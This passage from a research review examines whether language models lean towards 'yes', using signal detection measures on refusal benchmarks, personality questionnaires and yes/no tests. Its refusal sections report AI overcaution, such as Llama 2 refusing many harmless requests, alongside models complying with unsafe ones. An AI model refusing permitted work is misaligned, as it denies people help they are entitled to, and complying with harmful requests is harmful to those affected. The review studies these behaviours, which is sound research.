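Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such requests by hand for *XSTest*. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use figures of speech, and others are harmless because of their setting, such as a request about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts, changing as little as possible, for example replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

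The safe and unsafe requests in the test gave opposite impressions of the models of the time. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 22%. An early model from the French company Mistral refused fewer than 2% of the safe requests and would have looked nearly perfect on those alone, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

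Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, noted that the better of the newer models already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe requests, and built a much larger test automatically. They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as several harmless ones, then used a panel of three other models to remove any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. About 1,000 of them, each refused by at least three leading models, form a hard subset. The test also includes a separate set of about 600 harmful requests to detect models that comply with everything.

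Automatic screening passes some harmful requests as harmless. In an illustrative calculation by Cui and colleagues, 1.8% of the requests that pass are harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. A model that refuses these mislabelled requests is not over-refusing. Capable models are especially likely to refuse them, so the hard subset may contain a disproportionate number of them.

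### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Signal detection theory provides formulas for combining a model's responses to the two kinds of request. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend it for any area of psychology where people must distinguish two types of stimuli. A model that decides what to refuse has a similar task.

We assume that the model scores each request by how harmful it appears and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. We also assume that the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and that those of harmful requests form a curve of the same width around a higher value. The discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. We express both in standard deviations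 of the curves, a measure of their width.

We can't observe the curves, but we can work out both quantities from two refusal rates. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If the threshold lies t units above the centre of the harmless curve, then z(F) = −t. The centre of the harmful curve is d′ units higher, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting gives the discrimination:

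d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint between the centres lies at d′/2, so the criterion is t − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

As with the questionnaire, a difference measures substance and a sum measures style. A positive c indicates a tendency to comply, much as a positive b indicates a tendency to agree.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless lookalikes, and after fine-tuning it refuses only 70% of the harmful ones. The explanation depends on what has happened to the lookalikes:

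| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| After a threshold shift | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| After a loss of discrimination | 70% | 43% | 0.70 | −0.17 |

After a threshold shift, the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before. Given one random request of each kind, it would rank the harmful one as more harmful about 98% of the time, both before and after the shift. With the loss of discrimination in the last row, this figure falls to 69%, and the model refuses many more harmless requests but fewer harmful ones.

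Many results will fall between these extremes. If the model still refuses 10% of the lookalikes, d′ falls to 1.81 and c rises to 0.38. The value of c can rise this way even if the threshold stays where it was, provided the model now rates harmful requests as milder than before. That brings the centre of their curve closer to the threshold and lowers the midpoint from which we measure c. Researchers should therefore report H and F alongside d′ and c.

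Acquiescence might also take the form of automatic compliance, which does not look like a threshold shift. If fine-tuning makes the model comply automatically with about a quarter of all requests and judge the rest as before, H falls from 95% to 70% and F from 10% to about 7%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.97, which looks like a serious loss of discrimination, although the model recognises harm as well as before. With 250 lookalikes, chance could easily account for the difference between 7% and 10%, so researchers would need a much larger test to tell whether the model is complying automatically or harmful requests appear milder to it.

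The covariance argument also applies to refusal. Since z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, the covariance of z(H) and z(F) across models equals the variance of c minus a quarter of the variance of d′. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This suggests that the models that looked safest were mostly the ones readiest to refuse anything suspicious. Some of the models tested had helped to select the hard requests, which may have strengthened the correlation.

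### How researchers have applied signal detection to refusal

In 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth used these signal detection formulas to study how system prompts affect refusal in 13 models. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. More explicit instructions also made the models readier to refuse, without reliably changing d′, which varied much more between models than between prompts.

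*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to models that handle images. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) instead uses the formulas to score models' predictions of their own refusals.

These studies do not concern benign fine-tuning, but refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests are enough to calculate d′ and c. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), for example, tracks both rates at successive stages of refusal training.

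### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that apparent harm varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. Suppose instead that the harmful requests range from mildly dubious to appalling, so that their curve is one and a half times as wide. Raising only the threshold until H falls from 95% to 70% would then increase the calculated d′ from 2.93 to 3.49, even though the model had become no better at recognising harm. Researchers can check for this by varying the threshold, for instance with stricter and looser system prompts, and seeing whether d′ stays the same.

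Calculations also become unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The z of exactly 0% is minus infinity, so researchers usually add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. If a model refuses none of 250 lookalikes, its adjusted rate is 0.2%, and if it refuses one, the adjusted rate is 0.6%. That one refusal changes d′ by more than a third of a unit. The problem is common because, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, current models come close to the best possible score on the older over-refusal tests. If a model refuses almost no lookalikes before fine-tuning, F can fall only slightly, so a threshold shift will be hard to detect.

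Lookalikes may differ from harmful requests in ways other than harmfulness. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a large collection of harmful requests, each paired with a harmless lookalike. Half of the pairs differ by at least seven words. Among pairs where only one request contained "never", it was the harmful request in almost 14,000 more pairs than it was the harmless one. For "own", it was the harmless request in almost 15,000 more. A model could separate many of these pairs by vocabulary alone, and its d′ would then overstate its ability to recognise harm. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) has stricter matching rules. Both requests in a pair must have the same concrete topic and similar framing, and reviewers mark a request as uncertain if they can't tell whether it is harmful.

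Even with well-matched pairs, a single scale of apparent harm may be too simple. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that a prompt carries two signals, its meaning and its surface wording, and that alarming words can trigger a refusal even when the meaning is innocent. Röttger and colleagues similarly attribute over-refusal to models reacting too strongly to particular words. If fine-tuning weakened only this reaction, harmful requests and their lookalikes would both appear less harmful by a similar amount, because they contain much the same alarming words. The result would look exactly like a threshold shift. Researchers could tell the two apart by including harmful requests in bland language. A higher threshold would reduce refusals of these as well, but a weaker reaction to alarming words would not.

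The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. Llama 2's F on the safe requests is 38% without the partial refusals and about 60% with them. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question as a non-refusal, even when the request is harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that, in models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, compliance rates were generally higher than the rates of harmful answers, because some answers were safe without being refusals. If fine-tuning teaches a model to reply to harmful requests with harmless advice, H will fall even though the model has become no more dangerous.

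### Why a threshold shift is not yet a general bias

Even a clear threshold shift on requests leaves open whether the model also agrees with more statements or sides more often with users' opinions.

Dong and colleagues found that a model's threshold on one kind of task can be a poor guide to its threshold on another. They measured how readily 18 models approve an action on simple questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a dry room. They compared these thresholds with the same models' thresholds on four other tests, which included deciding when to call software. The correlation was close to zero on three of the tests. On the fourth it was 0.51, but this depended on three models.

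However, fine-tuning can create a shift that spreads to other tasks. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of four models to make them more likely to say yes to using a tool, then trained unaltered copies to imitate the altered models' answers. On six other tests, the trained copies became more likely to act, but their ability to tell when they should act changed little.

Part of this shift was only a preference for the word "yes". On the original questions, most of the shift changed direction when Dong and colleagues reversed the wording so that "no" meant acting. But the models also shifted on the two of the six tests that do not use "yes" as an answer. Dong and colleagues also trained copies of two of the models to imitate a mere preference for "yes", and these copies shifted less on those two tests. A readiness to act can therefore carry over from one task to another, although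 none of the six tests measured refusals of harmful requests or agreement with users' opinions.

To support the general acquiescence hypothesis, fine-tuning would have to raise both c on requests and b on a balanced set of statements in the same model. A rise in c from −0.18 to 0.90 with no change in b would count against the hypothesis.

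## Do language models lean towards yes whatever the question says?

Since 2023, researchers have tested dozens of chat models for acquiescence. Most show some bias unrelated to the question's content, but it does not always favour "yes", and some of it concerns the format of the answer rather than agreement.

### Early chat models agreed with opposites

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. The models often agreed both with statements that they were introverted and with statements that they were extraverted. The paper's "agree bias", which is twice the b of the previous section, averaged close to zero in people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the most biased models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Halving these figures gives b, so the models rated statements about 0.3 to 0.75 points too high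 on a five-point scale. A program that always answered "strongly agree" would have a b of 2.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were well outside the normal human range for acquiescence bias. GPT-4 was more biased than 89% of the people.

Sühr and colleagues also had the models answer a second questionnaire as a hundred different characters. People who agree more with its forward-keyed items on a trait agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. GPT-4's characters showed this pattern only weakly, and the other two models' characters did not show it. All three models leaned towards agreement, which raised the suspicion that language models in general tend to agree regardless of the question.

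### Fifty-six models lean in both directions

Meyer and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in 2026. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 chat models (46 open-weight and ten proprietary) and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They asked each item in a fresh conversation so that a model could not adjust an answer to fit its earlier ones.

Among people, the average rating of a trait's forward-keyed items correlated negatively with the average rating of its reverse-keyed items, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Someone who agreed with "I worry about things" tended to disagree with "I keep my cool". Among models, the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that rated one of these statements highly tended to rate the other highly too. These correlations are the source of the estimate in the previous section that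 bias accounts for most of the differences between models but little of the difference between people.

Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so the models were not simply overlooking the word "not". Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased. On two of the five traits their bias was about as large as the typical person's, and on two others it was about twice as large.

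A second set of tests, on willingness to take risks, included choices between gambles. A model that always chooses option B will look adventurous when B is the riskier gamble and cautious when A is. The models were more biased on the risk tests than on the personality questionnaire. But what Meyer and colleagues call response bias is broader than acquiescence, because choosing B does not involve agreeing with anything. A model's bias was also more stable within one questionnaire than between questionnaires and choice tasks. Similarly, people who acquiesce on one set of items often do not on another.

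The bias can easily look like a personality trait. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked highly consistent, with reliability scores between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a real trait. On balanced tests, the consistency fell to about zero. Across 29 tests, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of answers was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

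Some of the 56 models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy and other known effects of post-training. They reason that if training to please users had made the models acquiescent, the bias should run in one direction. They also reason that if training had led the models to present themselves favourably, they would have claimed to be agreeable and calm, which would have shown up as a trait rather than a bias.

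This is a good argument against the idea that post-training makes every model lean towards yes. It is a weaker argument that post-training plays no part, because developers train their models on different data, which could push them in different directions. It also has little bearing on sycophancy, since a questionnaire item involves no user for the model to side with.

### When disagreeing with both statements is sincere

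A negative bias may sometimes come from the content of the items rather than from a response style. Meyer and colleagues note that many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume the respondent has a body or a will. A model that denies having feelings might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The equations would count this as nay-saying, although the model is responding to the content of both statements.

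Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found signs that models differ in this way. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47% of the variation in the models' scores. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated the content of 300 items. Models at one end of the dimension were more willing to endorse statements about inner life, and models at the other end were more willing to endorse statements that make a good impression.

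The link with inner life also appeared when the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human. The models then disagreed less with one another, mostly on the items that had placed them on the dimension. Still, the students' ratings explained only 22% of the differences in how strongly items were tied to the dimension, so most of its meaning is unknown. Plisiecki and colleagues hypothesise that post-training produces the dimension by teaching models to be agreeable but not to pose as human. This matters for testing the general acquiescence hypothesis with personality questionnaires, because fine-tuning that made a model more willing to talk about its feelings could raise its agreement with many statements without making it acquiescent.

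### A reported lean towards "no"

Questions about a text avoid this problem, because the answer does not depend on what the model is. Braun used nine tasks based on legal documents, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In some the model had to judge whether a contract clause was valid, in others whether a sentence was a definition or whether one statement followed from another. Five models from Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI answered every question in five versions:

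- a neutral one ("What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the options)
- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, all five models called fewer clauses valid when the question proposed that answer, whereas acquiescent models would have called more of them valid. Mistral's model, for example, chose the equivalent of "void" for 20% of the items in the neutral version, but answered "no" to 62% of them when the question was "Is this clause valid?" Four of the five models also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they had chosen "void" in the neutral one. Braun concluded that the models have a bias towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish, the wording also affected the answers,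 but Braun found no clear pattern.

The published counts do not support this conclusion well. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so we should compare it with "valid" in the neutral version, not with "void". The "agree" and "disagree" versions also work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed survey item. A model that answers by content alone should say "no" to one of the two, so its "no" rate should average 50% across them. The table gives the English results, calculated from Braun's counts.

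| Model | "Void" or equivalent, neutral version | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Average "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 43% | 51% |

By this measure, four of the models leaned towards "yes" in English and GPT-4o leaned neither way. All five models leaned towards "yes" in Polish, and the results in German were mixed.

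In the English counts, every model rejected the proposed answer more often when it had to say "yes" or "no" than in the neutral version. The models may have been reluctant to endorse a claim, which would be the opposite of acquiescence. Or they may instead have favoured the first option, which in the neutral version was always the proposed answer. They would then have called too many clauses valid in that version, making the other versions look negative by comparison.

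Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In Braun's English results, changing "do you" to "don't you" made every model say "no" less often. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues looked for acquiescence in language models by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say" to questions and found no consistent pattern, but Braun objects that a "yes" to such a question is ambiguous.

Other researchers have found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" on its logic questions and others strongly favour "no". It adds that calibration can often remove these preferences. Calibration means estimating how much a model favours each answer when the question has no content, then correcting for it.

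### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A model that answers "yes" affirms what the question proposes, produces the word "yes", and picks the option printed in a particular place. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate the three and ran it on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models judged 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, in 1.35 million trials.

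We first reverse the question by changing one word, so that half the time the model reads "Do you APPROVE" of an action and half the time "Do you OPPOSE" it. We can then measure the bias by adding together the shares of "yes" answers to each question and subtracting 1. The result is 0 for a model that says "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, +1 for a model that always says "yes", and −1 for a model that always says "no".

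The second step is to swap the order of the two answers in the prompt. The table shows how three imaginary models would respond. The first approves of the action and has no bias, the second always says "no", and the third always picks the last option.

| Question | Order of options | Approves, no bias | Always says "no" | Always picks the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes, no | yes | no | no |
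| Approve? | no, yes | yes | no | yes |
| Oppose? | yes, no | no | no | no |
| Oppose? | no, yes | no | no | yes |

If the options always appeared as "yes or no", the second and third models would look identical. With both orders, the average of the two biases measures the effect of the word, and half the difference between them measures the effect of its position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had the largest apparent bias. With "yes" listed first it scored −0.91, meaning it said "yes" only about 5% of the time across the two questions. The published figures imply a score of about −0.49 with "no" listed first. The average is −0.70, a strong bias towards the word "no", and half the difference is −0.21, a weaker bias towards whichever option came last.

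A preference for the word "no" could still hide a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, because both lead the model to answer "no". The third step is therefore to replace the words with neutral labels. The prompt might tell the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and other versions swap the letters, the order and the question. This removes any bias towards the word "no", but a model that prefers to affirm will still choose whichever letter stands for "yes", whether the question says "approve" or "oppose". Huang calls this preference verdict attachment. Sonnet 4.5 scored +0.04 on it, indistinguishable from zero. It preferred the word "no" and a particular place in the list, but had no general tendency to reject what the question proposed.

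OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also tested without reasoning, showed almost the reverse pattern. Its apparent bias was −0.08, which could easily be due to chance. With lettered answers, however, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest of any model. It chose the letter for "yes" about 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased model. The bias also appeared with numbers, symbols and other labels, and at every level of reasoning. An ordinary test with reversed questions would have ranked Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased model and Luna among the least biased.

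Verdict attachment is the closest thing in the experiment to acquiescence, since the model affirms both a question and its opposite, regardless of the answer word. But Luna's result depends on the pair "approve" and "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang reversed each question by asking about the opposite course of action, and Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. If Luna had a general tendency to affirm, its verdict attachment should have fallen less.

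It is also puzzling that the preference does not appear when Luna answers in words. Saying "yes" affirms the question as much as choosing the letter for "yes" does, so the pull of the word should include any attachment to the verdict, but it was −0.03. Perhaps Luna also avoids the word "yes" and the two tendencies cancel out, or perhaps the preference arises only when Luna has to translate its answer into a label.

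Reasoning reduced some of these biases but did not reliably remove them. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank by 0.70 when it reasoned before answering. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, while its apparent bias hardly changed. All 23 combinations showed at least one statistically detectable bias, and newer models were not consistently better.

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, with no "yes" or "no" involved. The biases were largest on dilemmas where these ratings were nearly equal. Where the ratings clearly favoured one side, the model usually gave matching answers to the two questions. Acquiescence in people was first described similarly, as a habit that matters most when they do not know the answer. A test of fine-tuning would therefore need some difficult or finely balanced questions, since a strong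 bias might not show on easy ones.

When Huang let the models answer in their own words, 97.5% of the replies committed to one side. Two other models read the replies separately and agreed on the decision 99.3% of the time. These decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. So the models mostly had consistent judgements that the yes/no format distorted. If fine-tuning changed a model's yes/no answers but not its free-text decisions, it would have changed how the model uses the answer format. That is much less worrying than making the model more willing to accept claims.

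### When apparent agreement comes from misreading

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. To test how well this works, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real employees in Lithuania, including their age, education and position, and asked them to answer 68 questionnaire items as those employees would. Two of the questionnaires, both about change at work, had forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The models agreed with these items slightly more than the employees did, by an average of 0.24 of the standard deviation among employees, and 29 of the 37 models leaned towards agreement.

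The models differed more from people in how they used the scale. They chose the end points 22 percentage points less often and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. This affects the measurement of acquiescence because the employees mostly agreed with the forward-keyed statements and disagreed with the reverse-keyed ones. A model that stays near the middle will agree too little with the forward-keyed statements and too much with the reverse-keyed ones, and these errors cancel only if they are equally large.

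Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) reported the two kinds of item separately in a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*. They tested 47 models that answer in text and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on the scale. The table shows how much more some of these models agreed than people did, again in human standard deviations.

| Model | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Both |
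|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 47 text models | −1.20 | +1.40 | +0.21 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 | +1.57 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 |

Acquiescence should raise agreement with both kinds of item. Solar Decide Flash shows this pattern, and three other decision models show it less strongly. The typical text model does not. It agreed less than people did with one kind of item and more with the other, as we would expect if it mostly gave answers near the middle.

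Kev 4B and Microsoft-Decision-1 have high overall scores only because of the reverse-keyed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think this fits misresponse better than acquiescence. Microsoft-Decision-1's average rating for "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 out of 5, while the employees' average was 1.86. The statement contains no "not", so a missed negation can't explain the model's high rating. The model seems to have failed to treat resisting new ideas as the opposite of welcoming them.

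Kev 4B's pattern could come from misreading, but it could also come from acquiescence combined with a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Acquiescence would raise agreement with both kinds of item, while avoiding the ends would lower agreement with forward-keyed items and raise it with reverse-keyed ones. The two effects could cancel on the forward-keyed items and add up on the reverse-keyed ones. As in surveys of people, adding statements that most respondents reject would help to tell these explanations apart.

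A model's answer format may also affect how much it agrees. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as a text model and as a decision model. Compared with people, the text version agreed 0.53 standard deviations more and the decision version agreed 1.48 standard deviations more. The two versions may differ internally, and their prompts were different, so we can't be sure the answer format caused the gap.

The first version of the earlier study used the wrong formula for acquiescence, subtracting the mean for reverse items from the mean for forward items. The result is zero for a respondent who agrees with everything and high for one who tells the two kinds of item apart. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected the formula in a revision.

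### Why these results do not reveal a cause

There is good evidence that chat models' answers often depend on something other than the content of the question, but much less that the models share a tendency to agree. Solar Decide Flash looks acquiescent on two questionnaires, and GPT-5.6 Luna does on one form of moral question, but nobody has shown that either model agrees indiscriminately across different kinds of task.

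None of these studies can show that training caused the biases, because they compare finished models with people or with one another. Sonnet 4.5 and Luna differ in pretraining data, design and post-training, any of which could explain why one favours the word "no" and the other favours affirming. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only post-trained models and recommend testing base models too. If a chat model has a b of +0.5, its base model might have had the same bias, a larger one or none.

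Many finished models lean towards disagreement, so if post-training pushes every model towards agreement, the push must be weak enough for other influences to outweigh it. A weak push could still matter for the general acquiescence hypothesis, which is about how much a model changes rather than where it ends up. A model whose b rose from −0.6 to −0.2 would have become more acquiescent, even though it still disagreed more than it should.

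## Does post-training create the lean towards yes or no?

Researchers can test how post-training affects a model's tendency to say yes by asking a base model and the chat model built from it the same questions. A base model may follow a question with something other than an answer, so researchers usually show it a few answered questions first, or compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

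### Moral dilemmas and the lean towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, suggest that training a model to be a chatbot makes it say "no" more. They gave moral dilemmas to people and to four chat models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1), asking each question in two opposite forms. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, one version asks whether you would leave the call to help and the other whether you would stay on it. A model that always favours inaction would say "no" to leaving but "yes" to staying. The two forms therefore separate a preference for inaction from a preference for "no", and the models showed both.

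One experiment used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's "yes" and "no" answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the gaps for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Only the last of the four studies investigated the cause. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, explains that that study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which is fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version strongly favoured inaction and the answer "no", and the other two did not. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had "induced the biases", but the paper's own summary reports only "some evidence"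 of this.

The careful version is better, because the claim about training rests on a single base model. That model's lack of a lean is also hard to interpret, since a model that barely processed the dilemmas and answered "yes" at random half the time would show no lean either. Centaur is more informative because it shows that fine-tuning need not push a model towards "no" if the data comes from people, who hardly have this bias. Chatbot training may only have taught Llama to favour the word "no", as in the largest biases that Huang measured, without making it more likely to reject what a question proposes.

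Still, if post-training made models generally acquiescent, we would expect the chat version to answer "yes" more often than the base model, but on these dilemmas it answered "no" more often.

### Factual questions and the move towards balance

The results differ for factual questions. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova asked why people tend to say "yes". People may feel social pressure to agree, or they may hear "yes" more often than "no" and pick it up as a default. Language models learn from word patterns, so if the second explanation is right, they should lean towards "yes" too.

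They tested eight open-weight base models and their instruction-tuned versions, 16 models in all, from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo). Some questions were about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, or whether a trolley does. Others were about a situation described in one sentence, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if Chao is making Yan's job easier. The right answer was "yes" exactly half the time, so a model that gave one answer more often than the other was biased.

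The models had biases, but no consistent lean towards "yes". When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on general knowledge, but three leaned towards "no" on the situations. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed some of these leans. Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that yes-saying in people is mainly social. That goes a little far, because the text models learn from may contain a different mix of "yes" and "no" than the conversations children hear.

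The instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions, by between 0.04 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 means always giving the same answer. All four models in a family also leaned the same way on a given set of questions and prompt. Tuning therefore seems to have weakened an existing lean, which would mean more "yes" answers from models that had leaned towards "no" and fewer from those that had leaned towards "yes".

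A follow-up, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), tested six newer pairs from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families and added questions on arithmetic and reading comprehension. This time all the models leaned moderately towards "no". The tuned versions were again closer to balance, so tuning generally made them say "yes" more often.

More "yes" answers could mean that a model has become acquiescent or that it has become better at recognising true statements. The published figures for Llama 3.1 8B let us check. If Y is the share of "yes" answers and A is the share of correct ones, then on a balanced set of questions:

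"yes" rate when "yes" is correct = Y + A − ½

"yes" rate when "no" is correct = Y − A + ½

On reading comprehension, for example, the base model said "yes" 9% of the time and was right 59% of the time. It therefore said "yes" to 18% of the questions where "yes" was correct and to none of the others. The table gives the results for all four sets, assuming that both versions leaned towards "no" on each, as Bhatt and Ivanova describe.

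| Questions | "Yes" when correct: base | "Yes" when correct: tuned | "Yes" when wrong: base | "Yes" when wrong: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 53.9% | 62.9% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 18.0% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| General knowledge | 60.5% | 82.7% | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| Situations | 35.4% | 62.8% | 3.6% | 12.8% |

On arithmetic and reading comprehension, the tuned model said "yes" more often only where "yes" was correct, so its accuracy improved. On general knowledge and situations, it also accepted more false statements. By signal detection measures, its ability to tell true statements from false ones barely changed on these two sets (d′ stayed at 2.2 on general knowledge and rose from 1.4 to 1.5 on situations), while its threshold for saying "yes" fell by about 0.7 standard deviations on both.

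The general acquiescence hypothesis predicts a lower threshold with unchanged discrimination, so these two results are evidence for it. But the base model rejected a large share of true statements, and the tuned model still rejected at least 87% of the false ones, so the tuned model was less biased overall. Affirming a statement also always meant answering "yes", so the base model might just have avoided the word.

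### Does a model have one lean to correct?

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to remove the biases, and their attempts bear on whether a model has a single general tendency at all.

Their first method measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model was given no question, and subtracted that preference from its answers. This should have worked if the model simply favoured one word everywhere. But on the situations, with worked examples in the prompt, it reversed the average bias and left it about the same size. The second method estimated the preference from a sample of the actual questions and corrected the remaining answers by that amount. It removed nearly all of the bias and slightly improved average accuracy.

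In the follow-up, Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction developed in one setting would work in another. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between datasets with the same type of question succeeded, and only 10% of transfers between models of the same family or between prompts. This is a strict standard, and the figures include multiple-choice questions as well as yes/no ones. Even so, if each model had one fixed lean, a correction from one set of yes/no questions should usually work on the next. The low success rates make it hard to see how fine-tuning could be raising a general tendency.

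### The same model moves the other way on politics

The pair of models that moved towards "yes" on factual questions moved towards "no" on political ones. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had filled in as candidates. They showed each model a politician's answers to 60 policy questions and had it predict that politician's answers to seven broader statements. One statement was that digitalisation offers far more opportunities than risks.

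| Model | "Yes" answers: base | "Yes" answers: tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 53% |
| OLMo 7B | 0% | 5% |

Since none of the seven statements had a reversed version, a fall in "yes" answers could reflect a change in the model's politics rather than its response style. The politicians' real answers provide a partial check. Averaged over the seven statements, the 8B base model's probability of "yes" was about 4 percentage points too high, and the tuned model's was about 10 points too low. A response style should have shifted all seven estimates in the same direction. But tuning made the 8B model overestimate agreement more on two statements, about state security and the environment, and lowered its estimates on the other five.

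The 70B model's accuracy at predicting answers also rose from 54% before tuning to 84% after, so much of its move towards "no" was probably a correction of earlier mistakes. OLMo's base version answered "no" to everything, though this changed when Haller and colleagues shortened the list of earlier answers. The models were predicting other people's opinions here, which is not quite the same as agreeing or disagreeing themselves.

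Post-training moved Llama 3.1 towards "yes" on facts and towards "no" on Swiss politics and moral dilemmas. The topics and the prompts both differed, and either could explain the reversal. Either way, the effect depends on the topic or the prompt, whereas acquiescence is supposed to be independent of content.

### Training on human preferences and leading questions

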